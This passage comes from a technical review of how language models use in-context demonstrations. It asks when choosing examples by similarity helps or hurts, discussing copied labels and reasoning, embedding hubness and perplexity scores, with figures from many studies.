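The formula works less well with five labels. A random label is right only 20% of the time, so copying should lower accuracy a lot. Yet on the two covered datasets with five labels, channel GPT-J scored 3.6 and 1.3 points higher with the nearest sentences. Similar text probably helps in other ways, such as by showing the model the kind of input it will receive, and this raises the value of a.

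Clean labels don't guarantee a high q either. In the Natural Questions experiment by Liu and colleagues, q was only 24% and a was about 29%. Retrieval raised the score to about 40%, although the formula predicts a drop if c has a single value for all questions.

The likely explanation is that models copy selectively. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of questions have a near duplicate in the pool whose answer is right 75% of the time, and the model copies it 80% of the time. For the other questions, the neighbour's answer is right 2% of the time and the model copies it 5% of the time. The neighbour's answer is then right for 24% of all questions, as in the experiment, but accuracy is 39%. If the same amount of copying were spread evenly over all questions, accuracy would be 27%. Copying therefore raises accuracy if q exceeds a on the questions where the model copies.

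### Close examples for long documents

For questions about a long document, q should be very low, since an answer taken from another document is rarely right. In *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of choosing demonstrations for ChunkLlama, a version of Llama 2 that can read longer texts. They used the closest training examples, the farthest ones or a random selection, measuring closeness by BM25, a similarity score based on shared words. Qasper and QuALITY are question-answering datasets, and QMSum consists of meeting summaries.

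| Dataset and model size | Closest | Random | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper, 7B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Qasper, 13B | 28.5 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| QuALITY, 7B | 33.9 | 35.6 | 35.9 |
| QuALITY, 13B | 46.2 | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| QMSum, 7B | 15.0 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| QMSum, 13B | 15.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |

The closest examples gave the worst result in all four question-answering rows and the best in both summarisation rows. The question-answering losses are small, 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with random examples, and An and colleagues don't report how much scores vary by chance. They suggest copying as a possible explanation but didn't test it. If copied answers are always wrong, copying on only 4 or 5% of questions would account for the losses on QuALITY.

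### Copied reasoning

A demonstration can also include the steps that lead to its answer, and a model may copy those. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found this problem in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, which aimed to avoid writing such steps by hand. They had GPT-3 write the reasoning for each demonstration and left it unchecked. For each question in MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, they used either the eight most similar other questions or eight random ones as demonstrations. GPT-3 got 82.8% right with similar demonstrations and 86.2% with random ones.

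In one problem, a chef has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes, each of which takes 9 minutes, and GPT-3 has to work out how long the rest will take. The correct answer is 63 minutes. The retrieved demonstrations were also about chefs and potatoes, and in each one GPT-3 had calculated the time for all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. It repeated the mistake and answered 135. With random demonstrations it answered 63, even though one of them contained a mistake about the cost of a restaurant meal.

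Without demonstrations, GPT-3 got 128 of the 600 problems wrong. It still got 33 of those (25.8%) wrong with random demonstrations, and 60 (46.9%) with similar ones. The overall accuracies imply that on the other 472 problems, it made about 50 errors with random demonstrations and about 43 with similar ones. So the whole loss from using similar demonstrations came from problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve without demonstrations, and on the rest, similar demonstrations were, if anything, slightly better.

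This pattern fits the formula, with q now the chance that the neighbour's method gives the right answer. Mistakes were not spread evenly. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the problems into eight groups of similar questions, GPT-3's error rate in one group was 52.3%. A question from that group has neighbours from the same group, so q is lowest exactly where the model most needs help. (Agents that reuse their own stored runs can repeat mistakes in the same way.)

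When the reasoning came from annotated training sets, the ordering changed, and similar demonstrations did better than random ones. They scored 48.0% against 47.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 39.7% against 36.2% on AQuA, which has algebra questions with multiple-choice answers. The GSM8K difference is negligible, but the comparison supports the view that wrong reasoning caused the poor result on MultiArith. Zhang and colleagues' method, Auto-CoT, takes one question from each of the eight groups, so at most one demonstration comes from the group with frequent errors.

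Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, found that demonstrations with similar questions do not necessarily mislead a model, even when their reasoning is model-written. Their method, ECHO, repeatedly rewrites each demonstration's reasoning, using the others as examples, until they all follow much the same pattern. They compared demonstrations drawn from the question's own group, from the whole dataset at random, and from a spread of different groups. They report that ECHO, unlike Auto-CoT, improved as the demonstrations became more alike.

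This counter-evidence is mixed. After one round of rewriting, ECHO did best with random demonstrations, not similar ones. Jin and Lu also used GPT-3.5, which makes fewer arithmetic mistakes than the GPT-3 model in the earlier experiment, so fewer of its demonstrations would have been wrong to begin with. Wrong answers in demonstrations also don't always lead to wrong outputs. For AQuA, two of ECHO's four demonstrations had wrong answers, but ECHO still outperformed a set of four correct ones written by people, perhaps because a consistent method is worth copying even if it sometimes gives a wrong answer.

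Stronger models also gain less from copying. In Jin and Lu's test on GSM8K, GPT-4o got 92.3% right without demonstrations, 90.9% with hand-written ones and 92.4% with ECHO's. When a is 92%, copying the neighbour's method improves accuracy only if that method is right more than 92% of the time.

### Choosing neighbours with likelier labels

If low q is the problem, a selector could try to raise it by looking at the labels as well as the similarity. Gao, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, did this for three classification tasks: film reviews with five grades of sentiment, online comments with 28 emotion labels, and types of sexist content. The right label for a new question is unknown, so they used the model's own two best guesses:

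1. Rank the training examples by similarity to the question.
2. Ask the model for its two most probable labels without any demonstrations.
3. Go down the ranking and keep only examples whose correct label is one of those two.
4. In stricter versions, keep only examples that the model itself misclassifies, or misclassifies as the other of the two labels.

Annotators labelled the comment "Ok! I like making friends" as "love", but the model was uncertain between "love" and "joy". Ordinary retrieval found four other comments about friends, only one of which had either label, and the model answered "joy". With four examples labelled "love" or "joy", it answered "love".

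Across tasks and settings, the share of demonstrations with the question's correct label rose from 30.9% with plain similarity to 44.2%. Average macro F1, which gives rare and common labels equal weight, rose by 1.5 points with the basic version and 2.6 with the strictest. Scores improved even though the selected examples were considerably less similar to the question. To find four suitable examples of sexist content, the basic version had to search the top 16 of the ranking, and the strictest had to go beyond the top 250.

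The share of correct labels can't fully explain the gains. The basic version had the highest share, at about 46%, but the strictest version gained more with only about 43%. Showing the model the correct labels for its own earlier mistakes seems to help separately. The comparison also has no random baseline. With plain similarity, the smaller of the two models scored about 45.5, slightly below the 46.8 it scored with no demonstrations.

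### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Newer open models still copy, though some do it much less. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test in which copying the closest demonstration and following the rule in the prompt give different answers. Each prompt defines made-up word endings. In one prompt, "-or" means "big", "-um" means "one" and "-nak" means "many". The closest demonstration gives "zud-or-um" for one big "zud", and the model has to give the word for many big "wug". Following the rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the demonstration's last ending gives "wug-or-um".

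Of 17 open models, six put at least 70% of these two answers' combined probability on the copied one, eight put at most 30% on it, and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the split, because Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. In a separate experiment on a 360-million-parameter model, Yang and colleagues trained the attention heads that favoured copying to ignore the closest ending. The model still never produced the right form, since lowering c in the formula doesn't help when a is zero.

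Training can also make copying more likely. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning models on prompts that contain demonstrations. Models whose training demonstrations were always similar to the question became more prone to copy labels regardless of the input than models trained with random demonstrations or a mix of similar and dissimilar ones. The stress test used shuffled demonstrations, so it shows a tendency to copy, not how often copying occurs in normal use.

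In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) took high-quality reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model of early 2025, and used it in demonstrations for five smaller reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems as demonstrations. One demonstration lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, three demonstrations lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%.

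Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to models copying intermediate steps from problems that only look similar, and they give examples. Accuracy partly recovered when they removed the demonstrations after the model had written its reasoning but before it answered. However, they compared similar demonstrations only with no demonstrations. Random ones might have done as much harm, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from similarity.

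There appears to be no published test of whether a frontier model copies the closest demonstration. The nearest study, *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026), measures how often models that take both images and text repeat the label of the most recent demonstration, whether or not that demonstration resembles the question. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, sorted photographs into four classes with 94% accuracy when it had no demonstrations. After one correctly labelled demonstration, its accuracy fell to 43%, and 83% of its answers repeated that demonstration's label.

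The copying formula fits this case well. A random demonstration's label is right for a quarter of questions, so some repeats happen by chance, and an 83% repeat rate implies c is about 0.77. The formula therefore predicts an accuracy of 0.77 × 0.25 + 0.23 × 0.94, or 41%.

Rostami also tested four commercial models. Three stayed accurate with more demonstrations, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, fell from 88% to 12% with four demonstrations and then partly recovered. That result comes from one run of at most 40 questions, and Rostami reports no copying rate for it. When arbitrary words replaced the class names, the same model improved with more demonstrations, so it could learn from them.

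## When examples look alike but need different solutions

In the experiments on copied reasoning, similar demonstrations did harm mainly when they contained mistakes. But a correct demonstration can also show a method that doesn't suit the new question. Problem A below is much like a word problem in *SALA* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and problems B and C are variations on it.

| | Problem | Steps | Answer |
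|---|---|---|---|
| A | Randy buys lunch for 10 dollars, then spends a quarter of what he has left on a 5-dollar ice cream. How much did he start with? | Multiply 5 by 4, add 10 | 30 dollars |
| B | Randy starts with 30 dollars, buys lunch for 10 dollars, then spends a quarter of what he has left on an ice cream. How much did the ice cream cost? | Subtract 10, divide by 4 | 5 dollars |
| C | A tank loses 10 litres through a leak. A fifth of the remaining water fills a 6-litre can. How much did the tank hold at first? | Multiply 6 by 5, add 10 | 40 litres |

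A and B share a character, a story and most of their wording, but A requires working backwards from the price of the ice cream, while B requires working forwards. C is about water, but its solution has the same steps as A's.

Cosine similarity will usually put A much closer to B than to C. Encoders learn mostly from pairs of related texts, which tend to share a topic and vocabulary, so an embedding captures a text's topic and much of its wording. An image embedding similarly captures the objects and layout of a scene. The method that solves a problem isn't written in the question, so an encoder would have to partly work out the solution to represent it.

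SALA is meant to compare the solution methods directly. A language model rewrites every problem as a sequence of operations. For problem A, the operations are naming the unknown amount, subtracting 10, taking a quarter, and solving for the amount that makes the result 5. SALA then embeds a description of each operation and aligns the sequences, which can differ in length. Ji and colleagues report that SALA did better on average than similarity-based selection on four reasoning benchmarks with three models. The approach depends on the language model finding the right operations for a question it hasn't yet solved.

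### Equivalent problems and near copies

*MathNet* (Alshammari, Wen et al., 2026) measures how often embeddings find a mathematically equivalent problem. Its corpus holds 117,088 olympiad problems and synthetic variants. Some variants reword a problem without changing its mathematics, while others change the mathematics but keep the wording. In one original problem, the task is to find every number n such that, for each divisor d of n, either d + 1 is prime or d + 1 also divides n. Its most heavily disguised equivalent is about a theatre manager arranging n seats in rows.

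Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a recent open encoder, ranked the equivalent problem first only 6% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 72% of the time. For the most disguised versions, the figures were 0.01% and 37%.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, used two encoders and 500 of these problems to examine which problem ranked first when the equivalent one did not. In at least 95% of these misses, the top-ranked problem shared more wording with the query than the equivalent problem did. In one case, a copy of the query with one inequality reversed had a cosine similarity of 0.860, while an equivalent problem with renamed variables had 0.821 and ranked fourth.

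The near copies were designed to mislead, and an ordinary pool contains far fewer of them. Rashid and Kellis also tested 336 recorded runs of an agent doing simulated household tasks of six kinds, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. With two of three encoders, the nearest run was of the right kind about 75% of the time, against 17% by chance. When they counted only matches that involved a different object, those two encoders did no better than chance. But about 70% of the misses by that stricter count were runs of the right kind with the same object, which would often make good demonstrations. In this pool, tasks with similar wording usually needed the same method.

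A poor match matters only if the model would have done better with a closer one. Alshammari and colleagues gave seven models 35 hard problems, each with the official solution to a related problem chosen by either an encoder or a human expert. The expert's choice led to better results than the encoder's for three of the seven models under human grading, and for all seven under automatic grading. Under human grading, GPT-5 scored 76.8% with no example, 75.2% with the encoder's choice and 86.6% with the expert's. Under automatic grading, its scores were 87.1%, 81.8% and 85.8%. With only 35 problems, standard errors reach 8 points, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

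### Up to 128 worked solutions

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested selection by similarity in much longer prompts, with up to 128 demonstrations. Three of their tasks require reasoning: geometry and number theory problems from a set of school competition questions, and DetectiveQA, which asks about clues in detective novels. Demonstrations for these tasks included the full reasoning supplied with the dataset. In the fourth task, BANKING77, the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 intents, which needs no reasoning.

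They used Qwen3-Embedding-4B to rank the training questions by similarity to each test question, comparing only the questions and not their solutions. They then built one prompt from the k most similar questions and another from the k least similar, including the solutions in both. For a third set, called "original", they did not use similarity. They averaged the results over five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of which are reasoning models.

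The most similar sets consistently beat the least similar ones on BANKING77, but on all three reasoning tasks they were consistently worse than either the least similar or the original sets. Chung and colleagues plotted the two reasoning models separately from the three others and found the same pattern in both groups. They show these comparisons as curves, with no table of accuracies, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

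Their explanation is that similarity between questions predicts the label well in BANKING77 but predicts the method poorly in the other tasks. For example, two customers who word a complaint alike probably have the same intent, while geometry problems with similar diagrams may need different methods.

In one example, the test question concerns a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees and cuts it into two pieces, and the task is to find the length of the longer piece. The longest side is 100, so the line must be 48 long to give the triangle the correct area. By Pythagoras' theorem, the longer piece is then √(80² − 48²) = 64. The retrieved demonstration also involves finding a length in a diagram full of right-angled triangles. However, each of its triangles has a 60-degree angle, so its solution halves 24 twice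 to get 6. Halving the side of 80 in the test question would give 40, which is wrong.

Chung and colleagues say that models tend to reuse the retrieved steps in such cases, but they don't count how often this happens. In a separate experiment, they tested whether the models use the reasoning in demonstrations at all. They kept every geometry question and answer in the prompt but replaced all the reasoning with the solution to the first problem.

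| Model | 16 demonstrations, own reasoning | 16, replaced | 128, own reasoning | 128, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 67.0 | 73.1 | 70.6 |

With 128 demonstrations, the replacement reduced the number of correct answers by 6 and 12 out of 479. Chung and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the models learn procedures from the demonstrations. But the drop is small given that nearly all the reasoning in the prompts was irrelevant, and most of the gain from using more demonstrations remained. Perhaps a model can ignore reasoning that plainly doesn't belong to the question above it and is misled only by reasoning that seems to apply, but the experiment didn't test this.

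The comparison also had no sets of intermediate similarity, so we can't tell whether similarity is a weak score for these tasks or one that fails near its highest values. Selection was also fairly mild in the longest prompts, because the 128 most similar problems are about the top 15% of the 870 in the geometry training set. The choice of demonstrations may also matter less at that scale. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that practitioners often choose at random for very long prompts, partly because other strategies perform about as well.

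The source of the reasoning may also matter. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B solved 22% of the geometry problems with 32 demonstrations from the dataset, and 36% when the demonstrations contained its own reasoning, even though Chung and colleagues had kept only attempts that ended in a wrong answer. They suggest that a model learns best from reasoning that is easy for it to follow. Similar demonstrations might do less harm if their solutions were in the model's own style, but the similarity experiment used only the dataset's solutions.

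### The order of the demonstrations

Order is another possible confound. Chung and colleagues listed the most similar set from most to least similar, which put the closest example farthest from the question, but listed the least similar set from least to most similar. They also found that order matters a lot for reasoning tasks.

Shuffling the same demonstrations into five random orders changed accuracy only slightly on classification tasks, as earlier studies had found. On reasoning tasks, accuracy varied more as the number of demonstrations grew. Llama-3.1-8B varied most, with a standard deviation on geometry of 3.6 points for 16 demonstrations and 8.1 for 32. For Qwen2.5-14B, the standard deviation was below 2 points throughout.

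To explain the variation, they treated the list of demonstrations as a path through embedding space. This time they embedded the whole demonstration, including the reasoning. With e_i as the vector of the i-th demonstration, after a step that reduces the number of dimensions, the turn at that point is

$$\theta_i=\arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i-e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}$$

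Each angle is 0 degrees if the path goes straight on and 180 degrees if it doubles back. The sum of these angles is the path's curvature. Across three mathematics tasks, curvature had a correlation of −0.55 with accuracy, so accuracy tended to be higher with smoother orders.

Their ordering method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a path through the demonstrations with short steps and gentle turns. Despite its name, it only reorders a set that has already been chosen. They tested it on GPT-5.2, a commercial model, and on Qwen3, with three tasks and four prompt lengths. It beat the original order in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average gain over all 24 was 1.6 points. The largest gain was 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations.

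The original order is a single arrangement that could have been poor by chance, so a second comparison is more informative. Chung and colleagues arranged the same demonstrations into a path that also had short steps but made sharp turns. The smooth path did better in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. This is good evidence that order itself has an effect. Smoothness is still a proxy score, though, and they haven't shown whether accuracy keeps rising as the path gets smoother.

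These effects could explain part of the loss from choosing examples by similarity, because each set in that experiment had one fixed order. A fair test would repeat every comparison with several random orders.

### Similarity in passage ranking

*PaRaDe* (Drozdov, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) had also found little connection between similarity and usefulness in a different kind of task, ranking passages for a search engine. The language model sees a demonstration of a query with a relevant passage, then scores each passage by how probable the user's query is given that passage.

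Researchers tried 100 random demonstrations, one at a time, on each query in a standard search test from 2020. For each query, they checked whether demonstrations with a more similar query produced better rankings. The correlation was statistically significant for only 5% of queries, which is the rate expected by chance at the usual threshold if there were no relationship. Even a true correlation of 0.1 would reach significance for about 17% of queries.

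The demonstrations were random, so few can have been very similar to any particular query. The experiment therefore shows that similarity is a weak guide to which random demonstrations help, but it didn't test whether the most similar demonstrations available would help. Drozdov and colleagues then selected demonstrations by a likelihood score instead.

### Robot demonstrations

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, compared similarity with random choice more directly, using a simulated robot. The robot's policy, the model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, has 2.9 billion parameters, which they left unchanged. It has 20 recorded demonstrations of each task. At every step, it retrieves the four recorded frames that look most like the current camera image and uses those frames and their actions as context.

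The researchers varied which five demonstrations these frames could come from. One rule took the five that looked most like the starting scene, according to the same image encoder that the policy uses. Another took five at random. The other two rules relied on measured usefulness, which they obtained for each task as follows:

1. Draw 60 random sets of five demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task ten times with each set, from ten fixed starting positions.
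3. Fit a regression that predicts a set's success rate from its members.
4. Use each demonstration's coefficient as its usefulness score.

The regression is

$$\hat{\varphi}=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where each row of X marks the members of one set, y holds the success rates, and both are centred on their averages. The constant λ, here 1, keeps the coefficients from growing too large. A demonstration gets a high score if sets that include it tend to succeed more often than sets that don't.

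They then tested each rule from 40 new starting positions on each of 19 tasks, for a total of 760 attempts per rule. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Set of five | 7 original tasks | 12 further tasks | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest measured usefulness | 77.5 | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| Most similar | 65.7 | 49.8 | 55.7 |
| Random | 67.5 | 48.5 | 55.5 |
| Lowest measured usefulness | 54.6 | 37.5 | 43.8 |

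The most useful sets beat the most similar ones by 10.8 points, and the gap was almost the same in both groups of tasks. The choice of demonstrations therefore mattered, but choosing by similarity did no better than choosing at random. In the paired attempts where only one set succeeded, the similar set succeeded 141 times and the random set 140 times. The difference between them was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +4.5.

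For one task, putting a wine bottle on a rack, the demonstration that ranked highest under the similarity rule ranked 19th of 20 in measured usefulness. Such single rankings are unreliable, though. When Li and colleagues computed usefulness separately from two halves of the starting positions, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14. The scores still carry some information, since sets at opposite ends of the ranking differed by 22.6 points on new starting positions.

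Li and colleagues also report how closely a set's average similarity tracked its success rate on the seven original tasks. The rank correlations ran from −0.14 to 0.33, with a mean of 0.10. This figure looks like strong evidence that similarity is useless, but it is hard to interpret. Each success rate comes from just ten attempts, and chance alone accounts for 73 to 100% of the variation between sets. Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation:

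$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{share of variation that is real}}$$

An observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true correlation of about 0.19 if 27% of the variation is real, and about 0.32 if 10% is real. If none of the variation is real, there is nothing to correlate with. Li and colleagues themselves call the adjusted figure unstable.

However, noise in the success rates doesn't change how much average success rises with similarity. By the formula for selecting on a weak score, a correlation of 0.10 would predict a gain of about 5 points from using the five most similar demonstrations, with a margin of error about as large. The direct comparison with random sets is better evidence because it measures that gain on 760 pairs of attempts. Its results make a gain of 5 points unlikely, but a gain of 2 or 3 points is still possible.

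Similarity did well at telling tasks apart when their scenes differed. The policy's success rate on training tasks fell from 87.9% to 1.7% when its context held demonstrations of another task. Li and colleagues therefore mixed the demonstrations of two tasks and checked which ones the encoder ranked nearest. For two pairs of tasks with different scenes, the five nearest always belonged to the right task. For a third pair, which shared a scene and differed only in the goal, about half of the five nearest belonged to the right task, as expected by chance.

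The results show no sign that similarity fails only when selection is strong. Similar sets differed from random ones by +2.1 points with three demonstrations, −1.8 with five and +5.0 with ten, so the strictest selection was not the worst. The researchers once claimed that the advantage of measured usefulness over similarity grew steadily with selection pressure, but they withdrew the claim because the pattern appeared on three tasks but not on all seven. The advantage was about the same with three and five demonstrations and vanished with ten. Similarity therefore seems to have been a weak score from the start, which is a simpler problem than Goodhart's law in the strict sense.

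Measuring usefulness took 600 attempts per task, or about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor. A simpler search tried ten random sets ten times each and kept the best. With a sixth of the attempts, it reached 73.8% on the original tasks, closing about two-thirds of the gap between similarity and the full method. Other selectors based on measured results involve the same trade-off. Using all 20 demonstrations required no selection and succeeded 72.5% of the time. Using only the five most similar succeeded 6.8 percentage points less often, though this difference could be chance.

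These results come from one version of one policy. Li and colleagues tried three other published versions, but none did better with the right demonstrations than with the wrong ones, so choosing between demonstrations would not have helped. They also kept only tasks of medium difficulty, which left 12 of the 73 further tasks they screened.

### Hubs

Some errors in similarity scores have little to do with methods or meaning. In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, a few items, called hubs, are often among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, while most items are neighbours of few or none. This effect, called hubness, is a flaw in the similarity measure, because a hub ranks highly for many questions because of its position in the space, whatever the questions are about.

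Researchers usually measure hubness by the skewness of N_k(x), the number of times item x appears among the k nearest neighbours of other items. The average count is always k, so every hub leaves many other items with low counts. The skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few items have very high counts.

In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) measured hubness for a widely used family of text encoders. Four ready-made encoders had a skewness between 6.6 and 11.5 on a collection of newsgroup posts, but only about 2 on news articles and questions from a web forum. The newsgroup collection includes 268 posts that are empty or contain only spaces. With another encoder they had trained, ten of these blank posts were each among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 other texts.

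Items near the centre of the data tend to become hubs, since they are fairly close to everything. Nielsen and Hansen reduced the problem by reshaping the embeddings so that they all lie equally far from the centre, and by requiring closeness to be mutual. On the newsgroup posts, these changes cut the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 7 to 9% for the four ready-made encoders. They made little difference on the other two collections, where hubness was low.

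Similarity scores also bunch together. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) shows that cosines between random centred vectors with m entries have a spread of about 1/√m, which is 0.036 for vectors with 768 entries, a common size. The best and second-best candidates are then so close that a slight rewording could swap them. The paper's experiments used artificial data, and real embeddings have much more structure, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

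Hubness can be severe in search systems. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test in which 6,980 queries each retrieved ten passages from a collection of 100,000. With one way of building the embeddings, 97.45% of the passages were never retrieved, so about 2,550 passages made up all 69,800 results, appearing 27 times each on average. Random retrieval would have missed only about half of the collection.

No published study appears to have measured hubness for in-context demonstrations. Measuring it would be easy, because counting how often each candidate reaches the top k doesn't require running the language model. With 1,000 questions, a pool of 1,000 candidates and eight demonstrations per question, the average candidate appears in eight prompts. If one appears in 200, a wrong label or an unusual method in that example could affect a fifth of the answers. A hub isn't necessarily a bad demonstration,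 though. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly tried to remove hubs without asking whether they are always a nuisance.

### When similarity is a good guide

Choosing examples by similarity works when more similar inputs tend to have more similar answers, or more similar methods if the task needs reasoning. In the copying formula, q was the chance that a neighbour's answer or method is right for the new question. This chance must rise with similarity, and keep rising up to the very close matches that the selector picks. BANKING77 probably meets this condition, but Problems A and B above violate it, as do the two robot tasks that share a scene.

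A developer with a labelled pool can check this before running any language model:

1. Treat each example in the pool as a question and rank the others by similarity to it.
2. Record how often the neighbours at ranks 1 to 8 have the same label, then those at ranks 9 to 16, and so on.
3. Compare these shares with the share for random pairs.

If similar pairs have the same label no more often than random pairs, similarity doesn't help predict the label. If labels match most often below the top similarity ranks, the closest matches are the wrong ones to pick. For reasoning tasks, someone would first have to label the solution method for at least a few dozen problems.

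Even when the condition holds, another score can work better than similarity. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, took the 20 nearest neighbours of each question in five text classification tasks. A second model, trained to give probabilities for decisions, judged whether each neighbour would be a useful demonstration. With eight demonstrations, choosing by these judgements raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 6.3 points over choosing by similarity alone. However, the judging models had 4 and 9 billion parameters, while the models answering the questions had only 1 and 1.7 billion. The judge was also given each neighbour's label, so it may simply have favoured neighbours with the label it predicted for the question.

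Better-matched examples can't help a model that hardly needs examples. Rashid and Kellis tested DeepSeek-v4-flash, a 2026 model, on 210 olympiad problems with no example, with a misleading look-alike, and with an equivalent problem and its solution. It solved between 67% and 70% of the problems in each condition. Nearly all its failures were answers that reached the length limit before finishing. On the 127 problems where it finished within the limit in all three conditions, its accuracy was at least 97.6%, even with the misleading example.

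## Likelihood scores: probable text and probable answers

Likelihood scores come from a language model, often the same one that will answer the question, so they could pick up effects that an encoder misses. They measure either the probability of the prompt's text or the probability of the right answer given the prompt, and these two can disagree. For example, a demonstration in everyday English may be very probable text and still push the model towards a wrong answer.

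### The perplexity of instructions

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed that models do better with prompts in familiar language. They tested instructions without demonstrations. On AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, small changes in wording changed the accuracy of OPT-175B, a large open model of the time, from 40.9% to 71.2%.

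For each task, they wrote a few instructions by hand and produced roughly a hundred more by paraphrasing them and translating them into other languages and back. They then averaged each instruction's perplexity over 1,000 inputs without labels, so the score needs no known answers. With OPT-175B and Bloom, another large open model, lower perplexity correlated with higher accuracy in 12 of 14 combinations of model and classification task. The correlations between perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.77 to +0.18, with a mean of −0.28.

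The table shows average accuracy over the seven classification tasks.

| Model | All wordings | Hand-written | Three lowest in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 53.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 |
| Bloom | 53.2 | 56.6 | 58.9 |

The paper reports gains of 1.8 and 2.3 points over the hand-written instructions. The gain over the average of all wordings, which is closer to a random baseline, is 5 to 6 points.

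The worst result came from Bloom on AG News, where the three lowest-perplexity instructions scored 51.0% and the hand-written ones 63.5%. Perplexity correlated with accuracy at −0.44 there. Given the spread among the 108 wordings, the formula for selecting on a weak score predicts a gain of about 11 points over the average wording, but the actual gain was 0.7. With only three instructions, the shortfall could be bad luck, or the correlation may not hold at the lowest perplexities.

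Perplexity also seems to depend less on the model than accuracy does. On average, OPT-175B and Bloom shared seven of their ten lowest-perplexity instructions, but only three of their ten most accurate ones.

Gonen and colleagues considered only sensible, readable instructions, and they warn that the finding may not extend to arbitrary strings. It almost certainly doesn't, because a prompt that keeps repeating one phrase has very low perplexity, since the model can predict each repetition, but doesn't specify a task. An automatic search for the lowest perplexity would need some other way to exclude such prompts.

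### The perplexity of examples

By contrast, Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, found no correlation between the perplexity of a training example's input and the average accuracy of prompts containing that example. This held for all their tasks and models. The best examples did not have extremely high perplexities, though, so perplexity might help to remove a few outliers.

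The two findings are compatible. As Chang and Jia suggest, the instruction study compared different wordings of the same request, while their own study compared different inputs. Perplexity depends on both wording and content. A film review full of rare names has high perplexity, but it may show the task as well as any other review.

Suppose the logarithm of perplexity is the sum of a wording part and an unrelated content part. If the wording part has a correlation of −0.5 with accuracy, and content varies three times as much as wording, the correlation for the sum is

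$$\frac{-0.5}{\sqrt{1^2+3^2}}\approx-0.16$$

A correlation that small is easy to miss in a scatter plot. Averaging over 1,000 inputs, as in the instruction study, removes most of the variation in content.

*Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Ye and Durrett, 2023) partly supports this account. In one experiment, Ye and Durrett varied only the explanation between the question and answer in each demonstration. Compared with using the original explanations, choosing the lowest-perplexity explanation for each demonstration raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points on three datasets. It lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on the fourth, StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

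### Translation examples

In machine translation, a demonstration's probability is weakly related to translation quality. In *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation*, Zhang, Haddow and Birch (2023) sampled 600 demonstrations for each language pair and tested them one at a time with GLM-130B, a model trained on Chinese and English. They compared seven features with translation quality, including the demonstration's length, its average log-probability per token, and how similar its two sentences are in meaning.

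Within a pool of good translations, the average rank correlations all lay between 0.04 and 0.23. When Zhang and colleagues added demonstrations from a lower-quality collection, the correlations rose to between 0.14 and 0.33, and the one between log-probability and BLEU rose from 0.20 to 0.33. The scores are therefore better at separating poor examples from good ones than at ranking the good ones, and a correlation measured in a mixed pool would overstate the scores' value in a pool of only good examples.

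The researchers also compared the demonstrations with the highest log-probability against random ones, on two test sets, with one or five demonstrations and two quality measures. The high-probability demonstrations did better in five of these eight comparisons and worse in three. All three losses were on Wikipedia sentences, the kind of text on which the researchers had found the positive correlations. The differences were small, so this isn't firm evidence that the correlation breaks down at the highest log-probabilities.

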